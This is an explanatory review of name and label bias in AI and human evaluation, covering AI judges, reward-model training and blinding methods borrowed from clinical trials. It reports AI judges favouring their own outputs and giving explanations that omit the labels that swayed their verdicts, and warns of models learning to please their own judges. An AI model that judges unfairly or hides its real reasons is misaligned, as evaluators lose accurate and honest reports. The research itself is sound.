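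An AI judge may react to names for some of the same reasons people do. It has learned from text in which people praise and criticise particular models, and its developers have often trained it further on people's preferences. Sun, Wu and colleagues found that AI judges rated health answers as more trustworthy when they were labelled as human, and Sun, Dillion and colleagues found that models, like people, gave higher ratings when they expected more. Researchers have hardly measured how people react to particular brands, so it is unclear whether AI judges react the same way. The effect of swapping brand names is much easier to test on judges, because they can grade the same text repeatedly under different names.

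### Swapping the names on blog posts

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write one short blog post for each of ten titles. The same three models then judged all 30 posts with no model names, with the true names, and with two sets of false names. They voted for the best post under each title and scored every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

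The judges' votes for their own posts show how much the names mattered:

| Judge | No names | Own name | A rival's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 44.7% | 25.8% as "Gemini" |
| Gemini | 45.3% | 11.3% | 51.4% as "Claude" |
| Claude | 46.7% | 60.0% | 54.2% as "ChatGPT", 18.5% as "Gemini" |

Gemini voted for its own posts 40 percentage points more often when they were labeled Claude instead of Gemini. Most of this difference was a penalty for the name Gemini, since the posts did almost as well with no name as with Claude's.

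Saraf and colleagues also write that judges favoured posts they believed to be their own, but these figures don't support that. Gemini voted less often for posts under its own name, and Claude voted for its own posts more often when they were labelled ChatGPT than when they had no label. Reputation is a better explanation. But every change of name also changed the names on the two competing posts, so no figure isolates the effect of one label.

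Across the whole experiment, votes shifted by up to 50 percentage points and detailed scores by up to 12. Informativeness scores moved most and conciseness scores hardly at all. The smaller shift in detailed scores does not necessarily mean that judges are less biased when scoring, because a vote records only which post came first. If three posts score 84, 83 and 80, a label that shifts a score by two points can change the winner every time. A small bias in scores can therefore become a large one in votes, which leaderboards and most preference data use.

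The experiment covered only ten titles, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The largest shifts are unlikely to be due to chance, but their size could differ a lot with other posts or newer judges.

### When the source changes the question

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, ran a far larger experiment. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and a Mistral model wrote 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 100 per cent under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 assessments. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the statement to an unspecified person, a person from France, China or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models.

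When no source was given, average agreement was above 90 per cent for every pairing of judge and writer. Agreement was lower on some topics, such as Taiwan's sovereignty, where DeepSeek agreed only 56 per cent with Grok's statements.

Agreement fell most when a statement was attributed to "a person from China". DeepSeek's agreement fell by 6.2 percentage points overall. On international politics, it fell by 24.4 points, compared with 14.2 for Grok and 2.6 for o3-mini. Attributing a statement to an unspecified language model changed each judge's average by less than one point. The experiment is strong evidence that a stated source can affect a judge, but the large effects came from a supposed human author's nationality rather than from any AI label.

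The judges' explanations suggest why. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwanese independence was 85 per cent when it came from "a person" and 0 when it came from "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok's agreement with a statement supporting universal public health care likewise fell from 95 per cent to 0 when it was attributed to an American. Both seem to have rated how well the opinion suited its stated author instead of whether they agreed with it. This is still a label effect, but clearer instructions might remove it. They would probably do less about a judge that gives text lower scores because it associates Gemini with bad writing.

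### Self-preference through style

An AI judge can favour its own work without seeing a name. In the medical experiment in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models answered the same questions and each then ranked all eight answers. The researchers measured self-preference as

self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model's own judge

If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, that model's self-preference is two places. Both rankings are of the same answer, so writing well doesn't count as self-preference. With the names hidden, all eight judges favoured their own answers, by between 0.3 places for the smaller Qwen model and 2.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This was true even of the two Qwen models, whose answers ranked lowest overall.

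Because there was no label, the judge must be responding to something in the text, perhaps its structure, phrasing or the kind of evidence it cites. It doesn't have to recognise the answer as its own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews research suggesting that judges favour models that behave like them, and text that they find familiar or would have been likely to write.

Some apparent self-preference may come from repeated mistakes rather than taste. A model that misread a problem when writing code may misread it the same way when judging the code. Pombal and colleagues gave judges criteria that a program could check, such as whether a piece of code passed a particular test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as to pass failing code from unrelated models, though it was right 97 per cent of the time overall, so this ratio compares two fairly small error rates.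 On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points, which could easily decide the order of leading models.

Hiding names does not reduce these biases. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, using several judges from different developers reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

### Separating the label from the style

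In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the influence of writing style by having models select prewritten sentences. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, and did this 30 times. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The models' selections were recognisably different, and a simple classifier identified the model from its selection 51 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

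Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. But some models made better selections, and almost every judge scored those models highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they also excluded two judges whose scores barely varied. For every quality, at least 81 per cent of these judges' ratings fell on two neighbouring scores. A different analysis that kept all ten judges also found no significant self-preference.

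The bias returned when the researchers labelled the selections. They paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally and described each as "your own selection" in some runs and as the work of "another language model" in others. Selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them. All ten judges showed this bias, but in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 raised scores for work labelled as its own and left other scores unchanged, while GPT-5.5 lowered scores for work labelled as another model's.

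Chae and colleagues repeated the test with AI-written research proposals, after having another model rewrite them all in a similar style. The label "your own" raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale, and also raised scores for novelty and excitement. But it lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, so a judge may not favour its own work on every quality.

### Why showing the names changed so little in the medical study

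*The Judge Is Not Impartial* appears to contradict these results. On 200 questions, revealing the names lowered self-preference only from 1.24 places to 1.15, a much smaller change than Saraf and colleagues' results alone would suggest.

Much of the conflict comes from the way the medical study measured bias, which was to compare a model's ranking of its own answer with the other judges' average ranking of it. A label effect common to all judges cancels out in this comparison, however large it is. Suppose the other judges place Claude's answer fourth on average and Claude places it third, so self-preference is one place. If revealing the names leads every judge, including Claude, to move the answer up one place, the ranks become third and second, and self-preference is still one place. The main pattern in the blog-post experiment was a shared effect of this kind, in which judges generally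 rewarded Claude's name and penalised Gemini's.

A shared label effect might explain part of the small fall. After correction for multiple tests, the fall was significant for only one judge, Claude Opus 5. In the main blind test, it had already ranked its own answers above 99.4 per cent of the competition, so it could hardly rank them any higher, whereas the other judges could. If seeing Claude's name led judges in general to rank its answers higher, the gap between its ranking of those answers and the other judges' rankings would narrow. The gap would also narrow if Claude saw its own name and corrected for its bias. Comparing each answer's average rank with and without its name would help to tell these explanations apart.

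The labels also differed. Chae and colleagues told each judge that a selection was its own. The medical study gave a model name instead, and a judge may know little about its own name because most of its training text predates its release. The medical labels were also always true. If a judge already favours an answer for its style, a true name may add little to that preference, while a false name works against it.

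The material may have mattered too. Medical answers contain claims that a judge can assess, and in this study they differed widely in quality. The blog posts were short and written to one template, so the judges had less to assess besides the name. The AI judges in the medical study were also about a year newer. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so how much each contributes is uncertain. But the results are compatible, because names can change which model wins without making judges favour their own outputs more than they already do.

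### Whether judges mention the label

Evaluators could find name bias by reading an AI judge's explanations if the judge disclosed that it had relied on a name. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six judges, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B, would do so. Each judge chose the better of two answers or two stories and gave a reason. The researchers added a line about each text's author, then swapped the two lines without changing the texts.

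AI judges tended to prefer whichever text was labelled as a human's over the one labelled as a language model's. On stories, swapping the labels changed the first text's win rate by 7 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 16 for GPT-4o and 45 for Gemma 3. The judges mentioned the stated source in at most 2 per cent of their explanations, instead giving reasons such as clarity and completeness. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) had earlier found no mentions in a test of two judges.

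The newer paper's title overstates its results a little, because some judges often mentioned other kinds of label. On factual questions, Qwen3 referred to the author's education in 76 per cent of explanations and to the answer's date in 57 per cent, and Gemma 3 did so in 58 and 46 per cent. Both also changed their verdicts when the labels changed. However, mentioning a label doesn't prove that it affected the verdict. Qwen3 referred to the author's ethnicity in 46 per cent of explanations on factual questions, though swapping that label barely affected its choices.

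The judges also had to state their choice before their reason, so the explanation could only justify a decision already made. A judge that reasons first might reveal more. Still, evaluators who read only the explanations would have missed nearly all of the source bias here, which was easy to find by swapping the labels and counting the verdicts that changed. Each comparison used only 100 pairs, so shifts of a few points may be chance.

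### How a name can reach a model that never sees it

Human label effects could also spread through training. If raters see the models' names when they give their preferences, a reward model trained on those preferences can pick up the raters' bias even if the company deletes the names before training. This can happen because the votes already reflect the bias and the text contains clues about which model wrote it.

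Write q for an answer's appeal without a name, and let n be 1 if the answer carried the favoured name and 0 if it did not. With b as the label term from the Bradley-Terry formula, the raters' votes follow

log-odds(answer 1 beats answer 2) = q(1) − q(2) + b × [n(1) − n(2)]

A reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that r(1) − r(2) matches the log-odds in the votes as closely as possible. The reward model can't see n. But it can learn, in effect, the probability p that an answer in a given style carried the favoured name. Over many votes on answers in these two styles, n(1) − n(2) averages p(1) − p(2), provided the company chose the models in each pair independently. The best-fitting scores are then approximately

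r(1) − r(2) = q(1) − q(2) + b × [p(1) − p(2)]

The last term rewards writing like the favoured model. The reward model only has to learn that, for example, answers that open a certain way win more often. It doesn't need to represent a company or a product. If style doesn't help predict the name, p is the same for both answers and the term is zero.

For example, suppose b is 0.2 and two equally good answers are written in different styles. Answers in the first style carried the favoured name 90 per cent of the time, and answers in the second style 10 per cent. The difference in p is 0.8, so the answer in the first style scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 higher. The reward model therefore predicts a 54 per cent chance that it wins.

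The next stage of training can enlarge this small advantage. Developers usually train a language model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving too far from its starting point. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, trace the same process for a different bias, where stressful working conditions change what raters prefer. If training reaches its optimum, a reward gap between two answers multiplies the model's original odds of producing the higher-reward one instead of the other by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, a gap of 0.16 multiplies the odds by e^1.6, or about 5. A model that used two styles equally often before training would then use the favoured one 83 per cent of the time.

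| Style carried the favoured name (answer 1, answer 2) | Reward gap if b = 0.2 | Use of the favoured style after training, if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 70%, 30% | 0.08 | 69% |
| 90%, 10% | 0.16 | 83% |
| 100%, 0% | 0.20 | 88% |

These effects are simulated, and they depend heavily on λ. A penalty ten times as strong lowers the 83 per cent to 54 per cent. Real training also stops short of the ideal end point, and real answers differ in far more than one style.

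Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that the average shift in preferences is proportional to the share of affected ratings. Reducing that share would therefore shrink this bias, but collecting more votes would not remove it.

### Why blind collection may not be enough

If raters don't see names and have no idea who wrote the answers, b is zero and labels can't distort training in this way. But some raters may recognise a model anyway. If one in ten does, and reacts as strongly as if the name were visible, the average label term falls from 0.2 to about 0.02. Blinding would then remove most of the distortion, but with λ at 0.1, a model that began by using the favoured style half the time would still end up using it 55 per cent of the time.

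The remaining bias is easy for a reward model to learn, because raters who recognise a model do so by its style, and the reward model receives the same text. It would also learn from wrong guesses, rewarding writing that resembles the model the raters had in mind, regardless of its source.

AI judges used in place of human raters favour text like their own even when labels are hidden, so training on their verdicts can teach a new model to write like the judge. Pombal and colleagues warn of a feedback loop when models improve themselves using their own judgments, because they may learn to produce text they rate highly without getting better at the task.

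### What researchers have measured in reward models

No published study appears to have traced human reactions to model names through to a reward model, but researchers have measured some of the steps separately. Labelling work as human-made or AI-made changes how people rate it, and programs can identify models from their style. There is direct evidence that models trained on preference data absorb its biases. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024), researchers added a preference for a certain format, or for longer answers, to their training data. When all the data carried the bias, every model they trained predicted the biased preferences with more than 99 per cent accuracy. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) likewise linked reward models' over-reliance on surface features to patterns in their training data.

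In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues provide the closest evidence on model identity. They had five reward models score 4,800 answers to real users' prompts. To measure how closely each answer resembled the writing of ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, they calculated how much more probable it was under each model than under the others. Reward rose with resemblance to some models and fell with resemblance to others. The correlation was weak on average, at about 0.1 in either direction, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models.

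Fein and colleagues conclude that model-specific style contaminates the rewards. That may be right, but this test did not hold answer quality constant, and answers that resemble a better model's writing may be better. Even if the rewards favored style alone, these correlations would not show that model names caused the preference. Raters may have liked the style itself, or the training data may have contained many good answers from the same few models.

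To measure this effect directly, researchers would need to show raters the names on a random half of the answer pairs and hide them on the rest. They could then train one reward model on each half and have both score the same new answers. If the model trained on named pairs consistently gave higher scores to writing that resembled a favoured brand's, and the gap was larger than the normal variation between training runs, the names would have caused the difference.

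## How to blind an evaluation and check that it worked

Medical researchers have treated blinding as a basic safeguard since about 1950, and about 60 per cent of clinical trials use some form of it. They have also measured what happens without it, which AI evaluators have barely begun to do. Their results support blinding, but less consistently than its reputation suggests.

### Two medical findings that seem to conflict

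*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) reviews trials in which two sets of assessors judged the same outcome, but only one set knew who had received the treatment. The main analysis covered 21 trials with 4,391 patients. Most outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed.

An odds ratio divides the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment by the odds without it, so a lower ratio makes the treatment look better. On average, odds ratios from unblinded assessors were 0.64 times those from blinded assessors (95 per cent confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), exaggerating the treatment effect by 36 per cent.

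Very few misjudged patients can produce a bias this large. Hróbjartsson and colleagues calculated that reclassifying a median of 3 per cent of the patients in each trial would have removed it. Suppose that 15 of 100 treated patients and 20 of 100 untreated patients fail to recover, an odds ratio of 0.71. If an assessor records five of the treated failures as recoveries, the ratio falls by 37 per cent to 0.44, even though the assessor still agrees with a blinded colleague on 195 of the 200 patients. Close agreement between graders who see model names and graders who don't would therefore not prove that the names don't bias the ratings.

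In the MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020), Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues reached a different result. They compared blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments, using 142 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of trials on one question) that covered 1,153 trials. For subjective outcomes, blinding the assessors made no detectable difference on average. The unblinded assessors' odds ratios were 1.01 times the blinded assessors' (95 per cent credible interval 0.86 to 1.18).

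Both results can be right, because their intervals overlap and a true average of about 0.9 would fit either. Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared two judgments of the same patients, while MetaBLIND compared separate trials, which could differ in many other ways. For instance, trials run under everyday clinical conditions may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits, which would hide any exaggeration. Some supposedly blinded assessors may also have worked out who received the treatment, which would pull the ratio towards 1.

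Selection could affect both studies. MetaBLIND had to leave out topics on which every trial was blinded, and these may be the topics where researchers considered blinding essential. Trials with two sets of assessors are rare and may come from fields where bias is unusually strong.

The comparison within trials is better evidence that knowing the source can distort a judgment. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later synthesis, rates the certainty of evidence from within-trial comparisons as moderate and from between-trial comparisons as low. MetaBLIND is a reason not to assume that the distortion is the same everywhere. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding where feasible.

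### The steps of a blind comparison

Evaluators first remove the model's name from everything the rater will see, including filenames, document properties and any sentence in which the model names itself. They also need to have different people collect and grade the answers. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), each participant put 62 questions to ten models and later rated the 620 answers with the identifying data removed. The participants had already seen which model wrote each answer, and may have remembered in some cases.

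The next step is to vary the order of the answers. If one model's answer always appears first, a preference for first answers looks like a preference for that model. Khan (2026), in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, shuffled the answers separately for each of his AI judges. *Response drift across frontier large language models* used a Latin square, which spreads each model evenly over the positions, so that tired raters at the end of a long session do not penalise one model more than another.

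Evaluators can also make the formatting uniform. Khan asked every model for concise plain text and removed stylistic markers where he could. This hides some clues to which model wrote each response, but Khan acknowledges that it may change how well each model communicates. A clear table is part of what makes a financial report good, so converting it to plain text changes the product being graded. Evaluators should therefore make formatting uniform only when it is irrelevant to the question they are studying.

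Results have to stay hidden until grading ends. Khan stored the key linking answers to models separately and opened it only after collecting all the rankings. Graders should not see running totals or one another's scores, since a grader who learns that "Model C" is winning may start to look for its strengths. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the human graders could not see the AI judge's scores. Hróbjartsson's team blanked out the results in copies of the trial reports before colleagues rated how subjective each outcome was.

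Finally, the evaluators ask raters which model they think wrote each answer, with "don't know" as an option. The best time to ask is after the last rating and before anyone reveals the names, because asking earlier can make raters suspicious and start them looking for clues.

### Blind expert grading in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied most of these steps to professional work. It is OpenAI's test of whether models can do tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the relevant occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional's work in 47.6 per cent of comparisons.

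The blinding was incomplete. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from filenames but left the style and content alone. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. In a footnote, the researchers acknowledge that experts might have inferred which model they were grading, but give no estimate of how often this happened.

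Leaving the style alone was reasonable, because Claude did especially well on formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Making the formatting uniform would have removed a real strength of Claude's. Removing the sentences in which Grok named itself would have taken away much less.

For GDPval's main result, recognising that an AI did the work matters more than recognising which AI did it. Suppose half the graders recognise the AI's work and mark it down by 0.7 in log-odds, the effect that human and AI labels had on Zhu and colleagues' crowd workers. Ignoring ties, a model exactly as good as the professional would then win 42 per cent of comparisons instead of 50. This figure is simulated, and experts who spend an hour on each comparison may be less biased than crowd workers.

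Pairs of experts agreed 71 per cent of the time, but this doesn't show that their grades were unbiased, because graders who share a bias agree more often. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) later used an AI judge to grade GDPval tasks, with identities masked and positions balanced. The judge received text with some identity clues removed, along with images of the finished documents to preserve the layout.

### Bang's blinding index

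Once raters have guessed, Bang's blinding index summarises how well they did:

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all raters, including those who answered "don't know"

If 50 of 100 raters guess correctly, 20 guess wrongly and 30 don't know, the index is (50 − 20) / 100 = 0.30. It is 1 when everyone guesses correctly, −1 when everyone guesses wrongly, and 0 when right and wrong guesses are equal in number. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, list two rules of thumb for good blinding: an index less than 0.2 from zero or, less strictly, less than 0.3. An index of 0.30 fails both, the second only narrowly. But with 100 raters its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.45, so the sample is too small for a firm conclusion.

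In one trial, cardiologists reviewed measurements of heart function without knowing whether an AI or a human specialist had made them. When they guessed the source of the AI's measurements, 557 guesses were right, 427 were wrong and 756 were "don't know", which gives a blinding index of 0.07. The index for the specialists' measurements was 0.09. Such measurements leave little room for personal style, but essays leave far more, and trained classifiers can usually identify who wrote them.

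Evaluators should calculate the index separately for each source. In an acupuncture trial, most patients in both groups believed they had received real acupuncture, so the belief could do little to create a difference between the groups. All 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed correctly, giving an index of 1, which on its own looks like a complete failure of blinding. Of the 21 patients who received the sham treatment, 19 also thought it was real, giving an index of −0.81. Raters who attribute every fluent answer to ChatGPT would produce the same pattern.

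The formula is meant for guesses between two options. If raters choose from ten models, random guesses are right 10 per cent of the time and wrong 90 per cent of the time, which gives an index of −0.8 even when blinding is perfect. Dividing the number of wrong guesses by nine before subtracting it from the number of right guesses makes the chance level zero. Evaluators can also avoid the problem by showing raters two answers and asking which one came from a named model.

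Other indices can lead to a different conclusion from the same guesses. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 15 guess correctly and 85 don't know. Bang's index is 0.15 for each group, which counts as good blinding. The newer Simple index, which ignores "don't know" answers, is 1, its worst value. Publishing the raw counts lets readers calculate whichever index they prefer.

### When quality gives the answer away

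People can correctly guess which treatment they received even when blinding has worked. Webster, Bishop and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials*, contrast two patients who correctly guess that they received the real antidepressant, one because of a dry mouth, a known side effect, and the other because they felt much better. Only the first guess suggests that blinding failed, because the second patient inferred the treatment from the benefit that the trial was meant to measure.

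The same thing happens when raters assume that the better answer came from the better-known model. Suppose no rater recognises either model's style, but each guesses that the answer they preferred came from the better-known model. If that model wins 65 per cent of the comparisons on merit, 65 per cent of the guesses are right and 35 per cent are wrong. The index is 0.30, as in the first example, although no name influenced any vote.

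Cases in which the famous model lost can help show whether raters guessed its identity from quality or recognised its style. In these cases, raters who guess from quality will nearly always be wrong, but those who recognise the style will still often be right. Evaluators can also ask raters why they made their guesses, as Webster and colleagues recommend for medical trials. A reason like "it used em dashes" suggests that the style revealed the model, unlike "it was the better answer". People don't always know their own reasons, so it would also be useful to check with a second group that guesses without rating anything.

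Some medical researchers have concluded that participants' guesses about which treatment they received are too ambiguous to collect. CONSORT, the main reporting guideline for clinical trials, included the success of blinding in 2001 but later dropped it. Webster and colleagues think this went too far, and cite a trial in which vitamin C seemed to help against colds. The vitamin tasted sour and the placebo sweet, so many participants could tell which they had. Among those who could not, the vitamin had no benefit. This subgroup was not randomly assigned, so it is weaker evidence than the trial as a whole, but the guesses gave researchers a reason to doubt the result that they would otherwise have missed.

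### What partial blinding leaves behind

A blinding index is most useful alongside an estimate of how strongly raters favour a name. Suppose two models are equally good, and 30 per cent of voters recognise one of them and favour it by b = 0.2. Those voters choose it 55 per cent of the time and everyone else chooses it 50 per cent of the time, which gives it an overall win rate of 51.5 per cent. The average label term is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the recognised model appears to lead by about 10 Elo points.

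| Share of voters who recognise the model | Apparent lead if b = 0.2 | Apparent lead if b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 points | 12 points |
| 30% | 10 points | 35 points |
| 100% | 35 points | 122 points |

The same calculation also covers wrong guesses. When raters compare two models, those who correctly identify the favoured model add b to its log-odds, those who mistake the other model for it subtract b, and those with no idea add nothing. The average change is b multiplied by Bang's index. In the example of 100 raters, that is again 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 10 points.

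This estimate assumes that raters had already made their guess when they voted, and that a guess sways them as much as a printed name would. Both assumptions probably make the estimate too high. It could be too low if raters think a third, more admired model wrote one of the answers.

### What style control can and cannot remove

Arena's style control, with which Li and colleagues adjusted the 2024 ranking for length and formatting, adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

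log-odds(A beats B) = s(A) − s(B) + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄

Each z term measures how much the two answers differ in length, headers, bold text or lists. It is the difference divided by the total for both answers, then rescaled. Before rescaling, a 20-token gap gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The regression estimates the weights g together with the models' strengths, and the ranking uses only the strengths.

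The original version of LMSYS's post *Does style matter?* gives length a weight of 0.249 and the other features weights between 0.019 and 0.031. One unit of the rescaled length difference was therefore worth about 43 Elo points, and one unit of any other feature was worth 3 to 5. After adjustment for these features, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

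LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method in April 2025 to emoji and to tone, which a language model classified on a scale from very negative to very positive. A very positive tone helped a little (0.029), a negative one hurt (−0.043), and the weight for emoji was almost zero (−0.004). Emoji may still have influenced votes, because if they revealed which model wrote a response, votes from that model's fans and critics could cancel out.

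Voters may favour long answers because they like detail, or because they infer from the length that an answer comes from a model they admire. Both motives produce the same votes, so the regression can estimate only their combined effect. A weight of 0.25 on length could be entirely due to taste, or 0.15 could be due to taste and 0.10 to brand. Style control removes both effects, although only the brand effect is bias.

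It also misses recognition based on features outside the formula, such as a phrase the model often uses. If voters recognise a model this way in most of its answers, their loyalty still raises its estimated strength in the ranking.

Arena could separate voters' taste for a style from their recognition of the model behind it by running the experiment described earlier, which reveals the true names in a random fraction of battles. Voters who see the names already know who wrote each answer, so the weight they give to length would reflect only taste, provided that seeing the names does not change their taste. Any extra weight on length in the anonymous battles would come from recognition.

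*Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no analysis can reliably correct for bias introduced by unblinded people. That seems too strong when researchers have measured the bias in an experiment, but it is a fair caution about using regression to correct for bias in votes collected for another purpose.

### Swapped labels and measured expectations

When the style reveals the model, or hiding the model's identity would spoil the product, evaluators can show labels on purpose and measure their effect. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) had people and 13 AI models choose which of two versions of a story better captured a literary style. Some saw each version labeled as written by a human or an AI, and others saw the labels swapped.

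As in the earlier examples, half the difference in log-odds between true and reversed labels gives b, and half their sum gives the preference with the label effect removed. The results of Zhu and colleagues, who also had unlabelled pairs, make it possible to test this correction:

| Task | Chose the human text, label effect removed | Chose the human text, no labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 48.0% | 48.8% |
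| Summarising | 40.8% | 45.0% |
| Persuading | 47.4% | 48.9% |

The correction comes within two percentage points of the blind result for two tasks and within about four for the third. The remaining gaps could be due to chance, or reversed labels may have swayed readers a little more than true ones.

An evaluator could use such an estimate to adjust other votes. If a product wins 58 per cent of named comparisons and its label effect, b, is 0.2, it would win about 53 per cent without the label. The estimate of b has to come from similar raters, tasks and dates, because a company's reputation changes. Raters also have to believe the false labels, which is unlikely if they know both models well. Evaluators need to tell them about the deception afterwards.

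*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* recommends adjusting for what users expected beforehand, which requires no deception. Suppose users expected 4.5 from assistant X and 3.5 from assistant Y, then rated them 4.2 and 3.9. Suppose also that among users of the same assistant, satisfaction tends to be 0.2 points higher for each extra point of expectation. The one-point difference in expectations then accounts for 0.2 of the 0.3-point gap in ratings, leaving X ahead by 0.1.

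Adjusting for the expectations raters report is weaker than swapping labels, because nobody assigned those expectations at random. People who give high marks to everything will report both high expectations and high satisfaction, so the adjustment would remove too much. A vague question about expectations captures only part of what people believed, so the adjustment removes too little. Asking about expectations also prompts people to think about the brand just before they give their ratings.

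### Rating the named product

Blinding is the wrong choice when the name is part of what the evaluator wants to study. A company deciding whether to buy an assistant for its staff needs to know how they will use it under its real name. If the staff distrust the brand, they may ignore good advice, and a blind test would overstate the product's value to them. Similarly, medical researchers can't disguise an exercise programme or a course of therapy, but Webster and colleagues note that such trials can still be rigorous if they use random assignment and an analysis plan fixed in advance.

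An evaluation can produce outputs under realistic conditions and still keep the grading blind. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through its consumer interface so it could use its file-creation features, then gave the experts the finished files unlabeled.

Safety is another reason to test with the name visible. If a hospital wants to know whether doctors will catch an assistant's mistakes, the doctors have to see the assistant's name, because trust in the name may stop them from checking. The hospital could give a random half of the doctors the same answers without the name. If those doctors caught 80 per cent of the mistakes and the doctors who saw the name caught 65 per cent, the name would have caused the difference, and the hospital should plan around the lower figure.
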